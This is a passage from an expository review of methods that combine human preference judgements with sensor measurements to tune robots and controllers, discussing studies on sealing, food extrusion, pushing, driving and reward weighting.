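Asking a person also slows the search. When Menn and colleagues tuned a swinging pendulum, 20 trials took about 5 minutes with random settings and about 15 with a person comparing the results. The method, like Bayesian optimization in general, suits machines with few settings. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviewed 110 studies on real hardware and found that the vast majority tuned fewer than ten settings.

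### Sealing a winding path

Roveda, Maggioni and colleagues (2021), in *Pairwise Preferences-Based Optimization of a Path-Based Velocity Planner in Robotic Sealing Tasks*, tested comparisons on a real sealing robot before most of this work. The robot's arm carried a sealing gun along a path with straight stretches and curves of different tightness. If the arm moves too slowly the sealant piles up, and if it moves too fast the bead gets thin. Of the eight settings that controlled the arm, seven shaped its speed on different parts of the path and one limited its acceleration.

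The robot first laid five beads with random settings, and an expert operator compared them with each other. The operator then compared each new bead with the best so far. The operator also judged whether each bead was acceptable overall and on five specific points, such as vibration and evenness on tight curves. The search steered away from settings that seemed more likely than not to fail one of these judgements. Roveda and colleagues used a simpler statistical model than a Gaussian process for the utilities, but otherwise followed much the same steps as Menn and colleagues.

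Roveda and colleagues compared the results after 20 trials with those of two other methods. In the first, someone tuned the same eight settings by hand and needed 30 trials to reach acceptable quality. In the second, an operator demonstrated the task five times and the robot copied the most representative demonstration. The researchers then measured the thickness of each bead at 60 points, taking the nozzle's width of 5 mm as the target.

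| Method | Mean thickness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 3.3 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Tuning by hand | 3.5 mm | 1.4 mm |
| Comparisons | 4.7 mm | 0.3 mm |

The thickness readings were not used in the reward, so they are an independent check on the operator's judgement. By choosing the beads that looked better, the operator trained the robot to make beads that were also much more even.

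The experiment gives less support for preferring people to instruments. Whoever tuned the robot by hand also had to judge the beads, so the gain over hand tuning probably comes from the optimizer's choice of settings. A laser scanner could have given thickness readings to an ordinary optimizer, but Roveda and colleagues didn't test this. They give practical reasons for avoiding sensors, such as dirt, poor light and frequent changes to the workplace, though they also propose adding a laser scanner in future. Newer methods, including those in Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski's *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) and *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026), can learn from both comparisons and measured values.

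### Satisfied operators

The case for letting people set the reward is weaker for sealing, where thickness is easy to measure, than for food texture. Erarslan and colleagues worked with a machine that heats a mixture of pea and hemp protein and forces it through a long cooling die to make a fibrous meat substitute. The operator sets the temperature, the water feed and the screw speed. The step sizes used in the study give about 16,000 combinations of these settings, and finding a good one for a new mixture can take a full working day.

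Three operators with different levels of experience each ran a separate search of 30 samples. A fourth operator had made the first 15 samples in advance, with settings spread evenly over the range, and frozen them. Each of the three compared these after reheating, then made another 15 at the machine. A new sample took five to ten minutes to make, and the operators had to judge it warm, so they compared each sample only with the one before it. They judged overall quality, considering features such as the length of the fibres and the force needed to tear them. Each operator answered "the same" only two to four times.

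All three operators said the final product was good enough for the next stage of research. They were then free to try to beat it by any method, but after one to four attempts each, none had made a sample they preferred. This is encouraging for a search of 30 samples, and the operators could use the method on a working machine without writing a formula for texture.

But the study had no independent measure of quality. The same person set the target, guided the search and judged the result, and Erarslan and colleagues don't report a blind test. After hours at the machine, an operator might be inclined to approve its output. The study also didn't compare the method with another optimizer or with a day of ordinary tuning, which Erarslan and colleagues say was impractical because each run uses so much machine time and labour. They present the study as a demonstration that the method is workable,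 and the evidence supports only that claim.

The three searches also ended at different settings. One operator preferred a balance of temperature and water, another found two distinct products acceptable, and the third wanted a lot of water. Menn and colleagues also saw people reach different results when three members of their laboratory each spent 15 trials tuning a small drone's backflip. All three started from the same settings and finished with a small flip, a round one and a fast one. That works well for a drone's owner, because each person got the flip they wanted. But a food company has to sell one product to many people, who may not share the operator's taste. Each food operator could have compared all three final products, which would at least have shown how far they disagreed.

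### A formula tested against an expert's choices

The sealing and food studies show that people can guide a search, but neither tests whether a formula could have guided it instead. De Witte and colleagues tested this at Ghent University with a robot arm that used a finger-like rod to push a square block about 40 cm to a target. Four settings determined how quickly the robot corrected errors in the block's position, its angle and the point of contact. A push took about 20 seconds with poor settings and about 6 with the best ones.

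Their expert wanted pushes that reached the target, took little time and stayed smooth. The team turned this into a cost, where lower is better:

J = a₁J₁ + a₂J₂ + a₃J₃

J₁ is the duration of the push, and J₂ is the squared distance between the block and the target at the end. J₃ adds up the squared sideways speed of the rod along the block, which De Witte and colleagues call aggressiveness. After some simulated pushes, the expert set the weights (a₁, a₂, a₃) to (0.1, 1, 1).

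On the real robot, the expert compared pushes without using the formula. Each run had 30 pushes, compared in 15 pairs. The first two pairs were random, and an algorithm chose the other 13. De Witte and colleagues tested three algorithms with three runs each.

The expert's choices didn't fit the formula. In practice the expert cared more about accuracy and smoothness than about speed, so the team adjusted the weights to (0.035, 7.5, 11), which gave the lowest costs to the pushes the expert liked best. Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking. Time now counted about one twenty-first as much as before relative to accuracy, and about one thirty-first as much relative to smoothness. An expert who had watched the task and chosen the criteria had still set their relative importance wrong by a factor of more than 20. The error may have come partly from the simulator, since the expert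 chose the first weights from simulated pushes.

The revised formula still failed to match some of the expert's choices that the team had used to revise it. Mismatches were rare among the best tenth of pushes but more common elsewhere. Once a push ended far enough from the target, the expert seemed to give more weight to other things. The team looked for a change in the expert's priorities during a run but found no clear pattern. Puzzlingly, De Witte and colleagues say the expert favoured gentle pushes over fast ones, but also report that aggressiveness generally carried less weight in the expert's choices than the other two terms.

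They then fit one Gaussian process to all the expert's comparisons to learn a cost function of the robot's four settings, and ran ordinary Bayesian optimization on it with no further human input. The pushes it found suited the expert and, by the learned cost, were even better than those from the runs the expert had guided.

That last comparison favours the learned cost because the learned cost is also the measure of success. Likewise, runs guided by the revised formula beat the expert's runs when both were scored with that formula. De Witte and colleagues also report that the learned cost matches the expert's decisions better than the formula does, but they fitted the learned cost to those decisions. A fairer test would fit both functions to some of the decisions and see how well each predicts the rest. The expert's approval of the new pushes on the real robot is more independent evidence.

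The study is also small. A single expert made all 135 choices, in nine runs of 15 comparisons, so the study can't show how common such disagreements are.

The learned cost also has a practical drawback. It takes the robot's settings as its input, so it wouldn't apply to a different robot and doesn't show what makes a push good. Daniel and colleagues' model took fingertip forces instead, and they could reuse it to teach the hand to grasp a wooden pestle without new scores.

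### Richer knowledge or inconsistency

De Witte and colleagues suggest that apparent inconsistency in an expert's choices may reflect how complex the expert's standards are. One push in their data supports this. It was slow and needed a large correction at the end, which the formula didn't penalize. The formula gave the push a fairly low cost, but the function learned from the expert's choices gave it a high one. The expert had probably reacted to a fault that the formula left out.

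But other disagreements could have more ordinary causes. The expert might have chosen differently on another day. Or the expert might have used only time, distance and smoothness, but combined them in a way that a weighted sum can't express, for instance by ignoring distance once a push had clearly missed. In that case the sensors had recorded everything necessary, and a better formula would have been enough to match the expert's choice.

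Research gives good reason to suspect that human judgement is inconsistent. For decades, psychologists have fitted equations to people's judgements and tested whether the equation or the person better predicts the outcome. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) combined 35 such studies and found that the equations did better overall, especially where the outcome was objective. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* explains that the equation applies the judge's own rule with perfect consistency, which no judge can do.

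The formula behind these studies, the lens model equation, separates inconsistency from extra knowledge:

rₐ = G Rₛ Rₑ + C √(1 − Rₛ²) √(1 − Rₑ²)

Here rₐ is the correlation between the judgements and the outcome. Rₑ is how well a linear equation can predict the outcome from the recorded information, and Rₛ is how well another can predict the judgements from the same information. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. C is the correlation between their errors, so it is positive when the judge's departures from the second equation tend to be right. If the second equation replaces the judge, its accuracy is G Rₑ.

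A judge with G = 0.9, Rₛ = 0.8 and Rₑ = 0.7 has an accuracy of 0.50 if the judge's departures from the equation are pure noise (C = 0), against 0.63 for the equation. If C is 0.3, the judge also reaches 0.63. So a judge can have knowledge that the equation lacks and still be no more accurate.

However, these studies aren't a fair test of an expert working at a machine. Most come from medicine, business, education and psychology, and many gave the judge a written profile with the same information the equation used. Those judges had no material to look at or touch, so they had little chance to show that they could perceive more than the record contained.

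The finding also supports one version of the case for human judgement. A utility model fitted to an expert's comparisons is a model of the judge, so a learner that follows it may do better than one that takes each answer at face value. Unlike the fitted instruments for beef and cloth, the utility model is updated with the expert's judgements of new products as the search reaches them.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a more direct test of whether experts know something the record lacks. They applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with internal bleeding. A standard risk score used nine recorded facts about each patient. The researchers paired patients whose nine facts were identical and counted the errors that swapping their admission decisions would add or remove. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond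 those facts, swaps would remove errors about as often as they added them. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping would have added an error in 42 and removed an error in 2, so the doctors were using other information.

Yet the score was arguably the better guide. Admitting every patient who scored above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients, while the doctors were right for 55%. It would have caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99%. Someone comparing accuracy alone would have concluded that the doctors had nothing to add. Alur and colleagues note that doctors may ask about blood-thinning medicine, which the score leaves out. An engineer who favours instruments could reasonably reply that the hospital should record a known fact like this, but that doesn't help with knowledge that the expert can't express.

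A factory could run the same test by pairing beads that have the same scanner readings but different ratings, installing the windows, and checking whether the low-rated beads leak more often. The test needs an outcome separate from both the rating and the reading, which the Ghent and food studies lack. Roveda and colleagues measured thickness independently, but they didn't test whether the operator's choices contained any information that thickness readings would not.

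When the aim is to please the person judging, as with the drone's backflip, there is no outside outcome to check the ratings against. The researchers can still test the judge's consistency by showing the same pairs again. If the Ghent expert reversed many of the disputed choices on a second viewing, inconsistency would explain part of the disagreement with the formula. If the expert repeated them, the researchers could next fit a more flexible formula to the same three measurements. Any repeated choices that this formula still couldn't predict would be the best evidence that the expert had noticed something the measurements left out.

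## The case for combining both signals in one score

An inspector can see a smear that a width scanner would miss, but can't see a width difference of a tenth of a millimetre. Engineers who favour combining human ratings with sensor measurements argue that a machine trained on only one of them wastes information the factory already has. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum.

The two signals first need a common scale. For the three sealant beads, one simple choice turns each signal into a number that is higher for better beads and equals 1 for a perfect one:

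r = (rating − 1) / 4

m = 1 − width error in millimetres

The combined score is

S = w·r + (1 − w)·m

where w is the weight on the rating. If w is 0 the scanner decides alone, and if w is 1 the inspectors do.

| Bead | r | m | S at w = 0.2 | S at w = 0.5 | S at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | **0.82** | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 | **0.75** | 0.78 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.63 | **0.82** |

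Bead A scores highest when w is below 0.40, bead B from there to about 0.73, and bead C above that. The middle range best supports combining the signals. Bead B ranks second on both, so it would not be chosen using either signal alone, but an owner who wants a dry car and a neat window would probably pick it.

### A weight depends on its scale

The formula for m gives a bead zero once its error reaches 1 mm. If the robot's early beads were often worse than that, an engineer might reasonably divide the error by 2 mm instead. The values of m would then be 0.95, 0.85 and 0.65. At w = 0.6, bead B scores higher than bead C on the original scale (0.76 against 0.69), but bead C scores higher on the new scale (0.83 against 0.82). Changing only the scale would therefore lead the robot to learn to make a different product.

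A weight of 0.6 can't be interpreted without knowing the scales of both signals. An exchange rate between rating points and millimetres of error is clearer. On the original scale, an extra rating point adds w/4 to the score and an extra millimetre of error subtracts 1 − w, so one point offsets w / (4(1 − w)) millimetres. That is 0.25 mm at w = 0.5 and 1 mm at w = 0.8. An engineer who finds a weight of 0.8 reasonable might not agree that one rating point should offset a full millimetre of error.

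Many learning systems set the scale automatically by dividing each signal by its standard deviation. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but how much one unit of each signal counts then depends on how varied the attempts were. If the width errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 mm early in training and 0.1 mm later, and the system keeps updating the standard deviation it divides by, a millimetre of error counts five times as much at the end as at the start.

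A weight that works well can also become less effective when another part of the system changes. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) tested weighted sums for steering a robot's movements. A weight of 1 worked best with small steering steps, but its score dropped to 55.6% when the steps were four times as large. A weight of 0.1 still worked with the largest steps but did worse with the smallest.

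### Weighting by reliability

If the two signals are noisy estimates of the same thing, statistics can supply the weight. Suppose a bead has a true quality q, and that r and m each equal q plus a random error. The errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviations σᵣ and σₘ. The combined score is then q plus w times the rating's error plus 1 − w times the measurement's error, and the variance of its error is

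V = w²σᵣ² + (1 − w)²σₘ²

The best weight makes V as small as possible. Its derivative with respect to w is 2wσᵣ² − 2(1 − w)σₘ², which is zero when

w = σₘ² / (σᵣ² + σₘ²) = (1/σᵣ²) / (1/σᵣ² + 1/σₘ²)

Each signal's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance, so a signal whose error has twice the standard deviation of another's gets a quarter of the weight.

Averaging several raters' scores reduces σᵣ, but by less if the raters tend to make the same mistakes. With n raters whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean score is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n, where σ is the error of one rater. The table assumes an error of 0.1 for the scanner and 0.2 for each rater.

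| Raters | Error of the mean rating | Best w | Error of the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.100 |
| One | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.089 |
| Four, independent errors | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.071 |
| Four, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.085 |

Four raters with correlated errors are barely more useful than one. Even a hundred would raise the best weight for human ratings to only about a third. A factory would need to estimate these errors and correlations from repeated ratings before using the rule.

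The weight doesn't have to be exact. With one rater, a w of 0.1 or 0.3 gives an error of 0.092, hardly worse than the best possible 0.089. But a w above 0.4 gives a larger error than ignoring the rater, and an even split gives an error of 0.112. *MAPL* (2026) reports a similar tolerance in robot locomotion. Its reward combined separate rankings of speed, stability and smoothness, and the exact weights mattered little as long as the more influential criteria had larger ones. AI models supplied those rankings, so the result may not carry over to human raters.

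The rule assumes that both signals estimate the same quality and that neither is biased. The sealant beads don't fit this assumption. If the errors were 0.1 and 0.2, the gap between r and m would have a standard deviation of 0.22. Bead C's gap is 0.65, and a gap that large would occur by chance in about one bead in 270. The inspectors and the scanner are more likely responding to different properties. In that case, w represents how much the owner cares about looks compared with width, and studying the raters' consistency can't determine it. People also find such trade-offs hard to state, as De Witte and colleagues' pushing experiment showed.

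Adding inspectors can make the combined score worse if they share a bias. Suppose all the inspectors overrate thick beads by 0.8 of a point, which is 0.2 on the scale of r. With one inspector and a w of 0.2, only a fifth of the bias reaches the combined score, and the typical error for a thick bead is 0.098, still slightly smaller than the scanner's. With four inspectors whose random errors are independent, the rule raises w to 0.5 because it treats their agreement as accuracy. Half the bias then reaches the combined score, and the typical error grows to 0.122.

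### Starting from measurements and correcting them

Engineers can also avoid choosing w, by using measurements for a first estimate and human judgements to correct it. Theiner and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Volkswagen, developed a method of this kind in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*. They wanted to adapt an automated car's driving style to its passenger. A computer can simulate a drive and score it cheaply, whereas each comparison by a passenger takes two drives. The method has two stages:

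1. The computer simulates drives with many different settings and scores each one with a formula. A Gaussian process fitted to the scores gives the first estimate, μ.
2. The passenger compares pairs of drives. A second Gaussian process learns a correction δ from the answers. The estimated utility of settings i is the sum μᵢ + δᵢ.

The correction starts at zero, so before the first comparison the estimate is simply the formula's. The chance that the passenger prefers drive i to drive j follows Thurstone's model with one addition:

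P(i preferred to j) = Φ( (μᵢ + δᵢ − μⱼ − δⱼ) / √(v + 2σ²) )

Here σ is the passenger's random error, and v is the variance of the first model's uncertainty about the difference between the two drives. Suppose the formula puts drive i ahead by 0.10, there is no correction yet, and σ is 0.04. If v is zero, the predicted probability that the passenger will choose drive i is 96%, so a choice of drive j would be strong evidence that the correction should change. If the lead is uncertain by 0.10, the probability falls to 81%, and a choice of drive j changes the correction less.

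Theiner and colleagues tested the method on five settings that control how strongly the car avoids acceleration, braking, cornering forces and sudden changes in these. The formula measured how closely a drive's speeds matched those typical of a group of human drivers. After 100 simulated drives and no comparisons, the method recommended settings about as good as those found by a search using 10 to 15 comparisons alone, so the first estimate saved the passenger 20 to 30 drives. It also steered later comparisons away from bad settings, which matters when the person judging the drives has to sit in the car.

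However, the passenger was simulated, because the researchers needed to know the best possible answer to measure how close each search came to it. This passenger preferred drives that resembled those of one particular human driver, while the formula scored resemblance to a range of drivers. These standards were similar enough that they were likely to agree, which made the first estimate unusually useful. A real passenger might care about something that speeds don't show, such as how close the car passes to a cyclist, and the saving would then be smaller.

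The researchers also tried a version that treated the two kinds of data equally and learned how closely they were related. It beat the search that used only comparisons, but its results varied more over five trials. Theiner and colleagues suspect that a few comparisons are too little data to estimate that relationship well. If so, learning the weights from data is harder than it sounds, and it may be safer to decide in advance which signal corrects the other.

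That decision also has a drawback, because the passenger's judgment always prevails in the end, even as new comparisons shift the balance between the signals. In the sealing factory, the same method would gradually adjust the scanner's estimate to match the inspectors' preference for thick beads.

Reinforcement learning has similar methods. *Residual Reward Models* starts with a prior reward, such as an engineer's best guess, and adds a correction learned from comparisons at each step. In a simulated button-pressing task, the prior came from demonstrations. Retraining that prior on comparisons left the robot at 20% success, while keeping it intact and adding a correction raised success to 100%. The method avoids hand-tuned weights, but its scaling still affects how much each signal counts. It rescales the prior to a standard deviation of 1 and limits the correction to between −1 and 1. With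 limits of −0.1 and 0.1, people's comparisons would have had much less effect.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, apply corrections more selectively. They argue that a hand-written reward usually goes wrong by overrating some bad behaviour. A reward for high average speed, for example, could lead automated cars to block a motorway's on-ramps. Their method compares the learner's attempts with those of an existing controller. Where the person agrees with the hand-written reward's ranking, the method pushes the correction towards zero. Where the person disagrees, it mainly lowers the score of the attempt they rejected, instead of raising the score of the one they preferred. If an inspector rejected a bead of perfect width because it was full of bubbles, the reward for bubbly beads would fall and other rewards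 would change little.

This method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It also beat the usual way of learning a correction, used in *Residual Reward Models*. But a computer generated the comparisons, and the test tasks were chosen because their hand-written rewards fail badly. It is less clear how much the extra rules would help with a reward that is only slightly wrong.

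### Fading, earned and fixed weights

Researchers were adding human rewards to automatic ones long before these methods. Knox and Stone's *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) mentions a 2006 system by Thomaz and Breazeal in which a learner in a virtual kitchen received the sum of both rewards. Knox and Stone described human reward as "informationally rich yet flawed" and the task's own reward as "poor yet flawless". A trainer can say at once whether a move was good, but trainers make mistakes and get bored. In their simulated test, a weak car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and its reward was −1 for every moment until it reached the top. That reward doesn't indicate which way to drive, but it can't be wrong, because the task was defined as getting out quickly.

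Knox and Stone trained a model to predict a human trainer's reward and tested eight ways of giving it to an ordinary learner. One was a weighted sum in which the weight on the predicted human reward shrank by 2% after every attempt, so it halved after 34 attempts and was practically zero by the end of a 500-attempt run. Two other methods also reduced the human influence over time, and these three were the only ones that beat the ordinary learner on total reward under both starting conditions. The most effective one left the reward unchanged and used the model only to influence which actions the learner chose.

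Reducing the weight on human ratings as training proceeds gives the learner guidance early on and keeps the trainer's mistakes from affecting the final behaviour. That makes sense if the task reward is flawless. But the width of a sealant bead is only part of what the owner wants, and a sealing robot trained this way would learn the same final behaviour as one trained on the scanner alone, only sooner.

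Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, proposed that the human's weight should depend on how good the advice seems to be. The system keeps several of the best strategies it has learned from the task reward. It also learns a strategy from the human's feedback and counts how often this one would make the same choice as each of the others. The human weight is

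w_h = Σ pᵢmᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the performance of strategy i and mᵢ is the share of choices on which it matches the human-based strategy. Suppose three strategies for the game Tetris clear 100, 60 and 40 lines, and the human-based strategy matches them on 80%, 50% and 30% of moves. The weight is (80 + 30 + 12) / 200, or 0.61.

With four non-expert trainers, this method cleared more lines in Tetris than a method with a fading weight. In a simulated soccer game, it still did better than learning without human input when about one in ten human inputs was deliberately wrong. But the formula treats agreement with successful strategies as a sign of reliability. An inspector who keeps objecting to bubbles that the scanner misses would disagree with the best scanner-trained strategies and so lose influence. The method suits tasks where the measured score is the actual goal, such as the number of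 lines cleared in Tetris.

Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, added human and sensor-based rewards without weighting them to train a small humanoid robot. The robot's elbow had to follow a moving target. The sensor-based reward was 1 when the joint was within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target and −0.5 otherwise. One volunteer pressed keys to reward or punish the robot while also controlling it with signals from the forearm muscles. Training on the volunteer's reward alone gave the worst results. Adding it to the sensor-based reward seemed to help, though one volunteer can't establish that. In simulation, the robot did better when the sensor-based reward reflected the size of the error and not just whether it was too large. A finer measurement may therefore provide some of what a person adds to a crude one.

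Mathewson and Pilarski also warn that adding the rewards can change the task. If the volunteer's standards shift during training, the robot's goal shifts too, even though the sensor's part of the reward stays fixed.

In *Iterative Cost Learning from Different Types of Human Feedback*, Arenz and Neumann avoid weights by treating every piece of feedback as a condition on a single reward function. If a person prefers one attempt to another, the preferred attempt must earn at least as much reward. An attempt with four stars must earn at least as much as one with three, and the function must match any measured reward exactly. They then look for a reward function that meets all the conditions and also makes a set of expert demonstrations likely. They tested the method on a simple grid world and calculated all the feedback from one true reward, so none of it conflicted. The sealant ratings and widths,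 however, rank the beads in opposite orders, so no single reward function can satisfy both. Someone would have to decide which conditions to relax, which raises the question of weights again.

### Finding a weight by experiment

If theory can't supply a weight, researchers can try several and see which works best. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, did this with an unusual human signal. People's brains respond in a characteristic way when they see a mistake, and electrodes on the scalp can pick this up. The researchers used recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot to train a program that estimates the probability p that a person would perceive an error. They then had a simulated arm learn to carry an object past obstacles, with a reward of

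task reward + α(0.5 − p)

where α sets the strength of the human signal.

| α | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.9 |

A moderate amount of human signal helped, but a large amount did harm. Kim and colleagues think that high weights amplify the noise in the brain signal and make the arm too cautious. The success rates have standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points, so the order of neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance. The last row also had the fewest collisions, and caution might be an advantage in an arm that has to work safely around people. The experiment therefore can't identify the best weight until someone specifies the arm's purpose.

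The best weight may not carry over to another task either. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), which also took its human signal from brain recordings, a weight of 0.7 worked better than 0.1 or 0.4. That study suggests starting with a low human weight and raising it during training, the opposite of what Knox and Stone did. They used the human signal as early guidance towards a goal set by the task reward, whereas raising its weight over time treats human preference as part of the goal.

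Equal weights are an obvious fallback, and Li and colleagues used them for their polymer fibres. *Robometer* (2026) offers some indirect support. It describes a reward model that learns from both comparisons and numerical labels of a robot's progress, and training worked best when the two counted equally. But those weights affect how the model learns, not how much each signal counts in the robot's reward.

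In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) show that the quality of the human signal can matter more than its weight. Their simulated off-road vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People compared 350 pairs of routes and ticked reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A neural network learned a human reward from these answers. The researchers normalized the human and task rewards, then added the human reward to the task reward with a weight of 0.2. The vehicle's success rate rose from 67.5% to 77.5%.

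They then tested which parts of the human reward had helped, again with a weight of 0.2. Two possible additions were the ticked reasons and a penalty on learned rewards that were very large or changed abruptly from moment to moment. Three annotators also judged the routes without knowing which system had produced them.

| What the human reward learned from | Success rate | Annotators' preference |
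|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Comparisons, reasons and penalty | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding a reward learned from comparisons alone to the task reward did no better than using the task reward by itself, and the annotators mostly disliked the resulting routes. The penalty made the largest difference. This fits the earlier point about scale, because comparisons fix only the order of the routes. Without a penalty, the network can assign huge rewards to a few moments, and a weight of 0.2 then has no stable meaning.

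The numbers are uncertain because the tests covered only a few scenes. The version with both additions scored 73.3% here, so the original ten-point gain may be partly luck. With a weight of 0.1, the order changed and that version had the highest success rate, at 78.3%.

### When a high rating buys off a fault

The most serious objection to a weighted sum is that a good score on one signal can make up for a bad score on the other. At w = 0.8, bead C scores highest even though it is outside the acceptance limit. The inspectors rate it 0.6 of a point above bead B, which at that weight makes up for 0.6 mm of extra error, and bead C is only 0.4 mm worse. Even at w = 0.5, a bead with a perfect rating could be 0.59 mm out and still beat bead A, which is nearly perfect in width. A learner will also tend to improve whichever signal is easier to raise.

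A sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose a fourth bead has a rating of 3.8 and a width error of 0.4 mm, and the robot can make only this bead, A and C. The new bead is within the limit and looks better than A, so some owners would prefer it. But it beats A only when w is above 0.60 and beats C only when w is below about 0.55, so no weight selects it. The same happens to any option that scores slightly worse on both signals than some mixture of the extremes, even if it is a sensible compromise.

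Multiplying the signals instead of adding them reduces the first problem, because a very low value of either one makes the product low. Arenz and Neumann describe an earlier method by Griffith and colleagues that derives one strategy from the task reward and another from human feedback, then multiplies the probabilities that the two assign to each action. For the three beads, B ranks first under the score r^w × m^(1−w) at w = 0.8, but C overtakes it once w passes about 0.83.

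Supporters of a combined score have a further reply, which is that the weight can vary with the situation. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, tested this on a real robot arm that had to press a bell from above without knocking it over. A person could take over the controls whenever the arm was about to go wrong. The system treated each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the robot's, and it learned a weight for human guidance that depended on the situation. After a takeover, the weight moved towards

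β = 1 / (1 + e^(−A))

where A is how much more reward the system expected from the person's action than from the robot's current choice. If the two seem equally good, β is 0.5. If the person's action seems better by 2, β is 0.88, and if it seems worse by 2, β is 0.12. Where nobody had intervened, the system pushed the weight towards zero.

The arm succeeded in 100% of its tests with the learned weight and 76% with a fixed weight of 0.5. The learned weight also averaged about 0.5, so the gain came from where the guidance applied rather than how much there was. The weight was highest near the bell, which a sideways approach would tip over. With human guidance but no learning from the task reward, the arm succeeded in only 34% of tests. A variant whose weight aimed for a constant 0.5 wherever a person had taken over also reached 100%, though the arm took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Much of the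 benefit may therefore come from ignoring human guidance in situations where no one had offered any.

The experiment used takeovers rather than ratings, and the ablation covered only one task, but the idea would also apply to sealing. The factory could set w at 0.8 for beads up to 0.3 mm out, then reduce it steadily to zero at 0.5 mm and keep it at zero beyond that. Bead C would then score 0.30, and bead B would score highest at 0.78.

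However, a varying weight can create new faults. An ugly bead with a rating of 3 has an r of 0.5. If its error is 0.3 mm, its score under this scheme is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. If its error is 0.4 mm, the weight on the rating falls to 0.4, and the score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56. The robot would score higher by making the bead less accurate, because the larger error reduces the influence of the poor rating. A learner that tries thousands of beads would probably find this fault, which an engineer could easily overlook.

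One way to avoid that fault is to keep w fixed and subtract 1 from the score of any bead whose width is off by more than 0.5 mm. At w = 0.8, this lowers bead C's score from 0.82 to −0.18. The penalty is too large for any inspector's rating to offset.

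## The case for giving each signal a separate job

Once the penalty for width error is too large for any rating to offset, the error no longer needs to be in the score. Engineers who want to give each signal a separate job remove it. They doubt that any single exchange rate between millimetres and rating points is right for every bead, so they use measurements and ratings to answer different questions.

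There are three main ways to give human ratings and sensor measurements separate jobs. An engineer can set limits on the measurements and use ratings to choose among the attempts that meet them. A person can compare lists of measured results, and the learner can infer from those choices how the person trades one result against another. Or the learner can find the best available trade-offs and let a person pick one.

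### Measured limits, then ratings

With measured limits, the learner solves a constrained optimization problem:

maximize g(x) subject to eⱼ(x) ≤ Lⱼ for every measured property j

Here x is the robot's settings, g is the utility inferred from raters' judgements, eⱼ is a measured error and Lⱼ is its acceptance limit. The sealant example has one limit, 0.5 mm. Bead C exceeds it, and the inspectors rate bead B above bead A, so B wins without anyone choosing a weight. The two signals don't need a common scale either. B would still win if the scanner reported inches or if the inspectors took a point off every bead.

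In a search with few trials, one round could go like this:

1. The robot lays a bead and the scanner measures it.
2. If the error is above 0.5 mm, the factory scraps the bead and no inspector has to look at it.
3. If the bead passes, an inspector compares it with the best passing bead so far.
4. The optimizer updates one model that predicts the width error and another that predicts the utility.
5. It chooses the next settings by multiplying the expected improvement in utility by the chance of passing, EI(x) · Φ((L − m(x)) / s(x)), where m is the predicted width error and s its standard deviation.

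Suppose one setting has an expected improvement of 0.20 and a predicted error of 0.6 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. Its chance of passing is 16%, so it scores 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.03. Another setting has an expected improvement of 0.06 and a predicted error of 0.4 mm, with the same standard deviation. Its chance of passing is 84%, so it scores 0.06 × 0.84 = 0.05, and the robot tries it first.

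Measured limits also help when every early bead fails. A reading of 0.7 mm is closer to the limit than one of 1.2 mm, so the learner can improve its beads before the inspectors judge any. An inspector's "fail" alone doesn't show how far the bead is from the limit.

### Limits that only a person can report

Engineers can't always write down a limit. In *C-GLISp* (Zhu, Piga and Bemporad, 2021), the person tuning a controller therefore answers three questions: whether an attempt was feasible, whether it was satisfactory, and whether it was better than, worse than or as good as an earlier one. An attempt can be satisfactory but infeasible if, for example, the controller drives a simulated car well but needs too much computing time to run on a real one.

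From these answers, the method estimates the chance that an untried setting is feasible (Ĝ) and satisfactory (Ŝ), giving the most influence to nearby trials. It then tries the setting with the lowest value of

a(x) = f̂(x)/ΔF̂ − δ_E z(x) + δ_G (1 − Ĝ(x)) + δ_S (1 − Ŝ(x))

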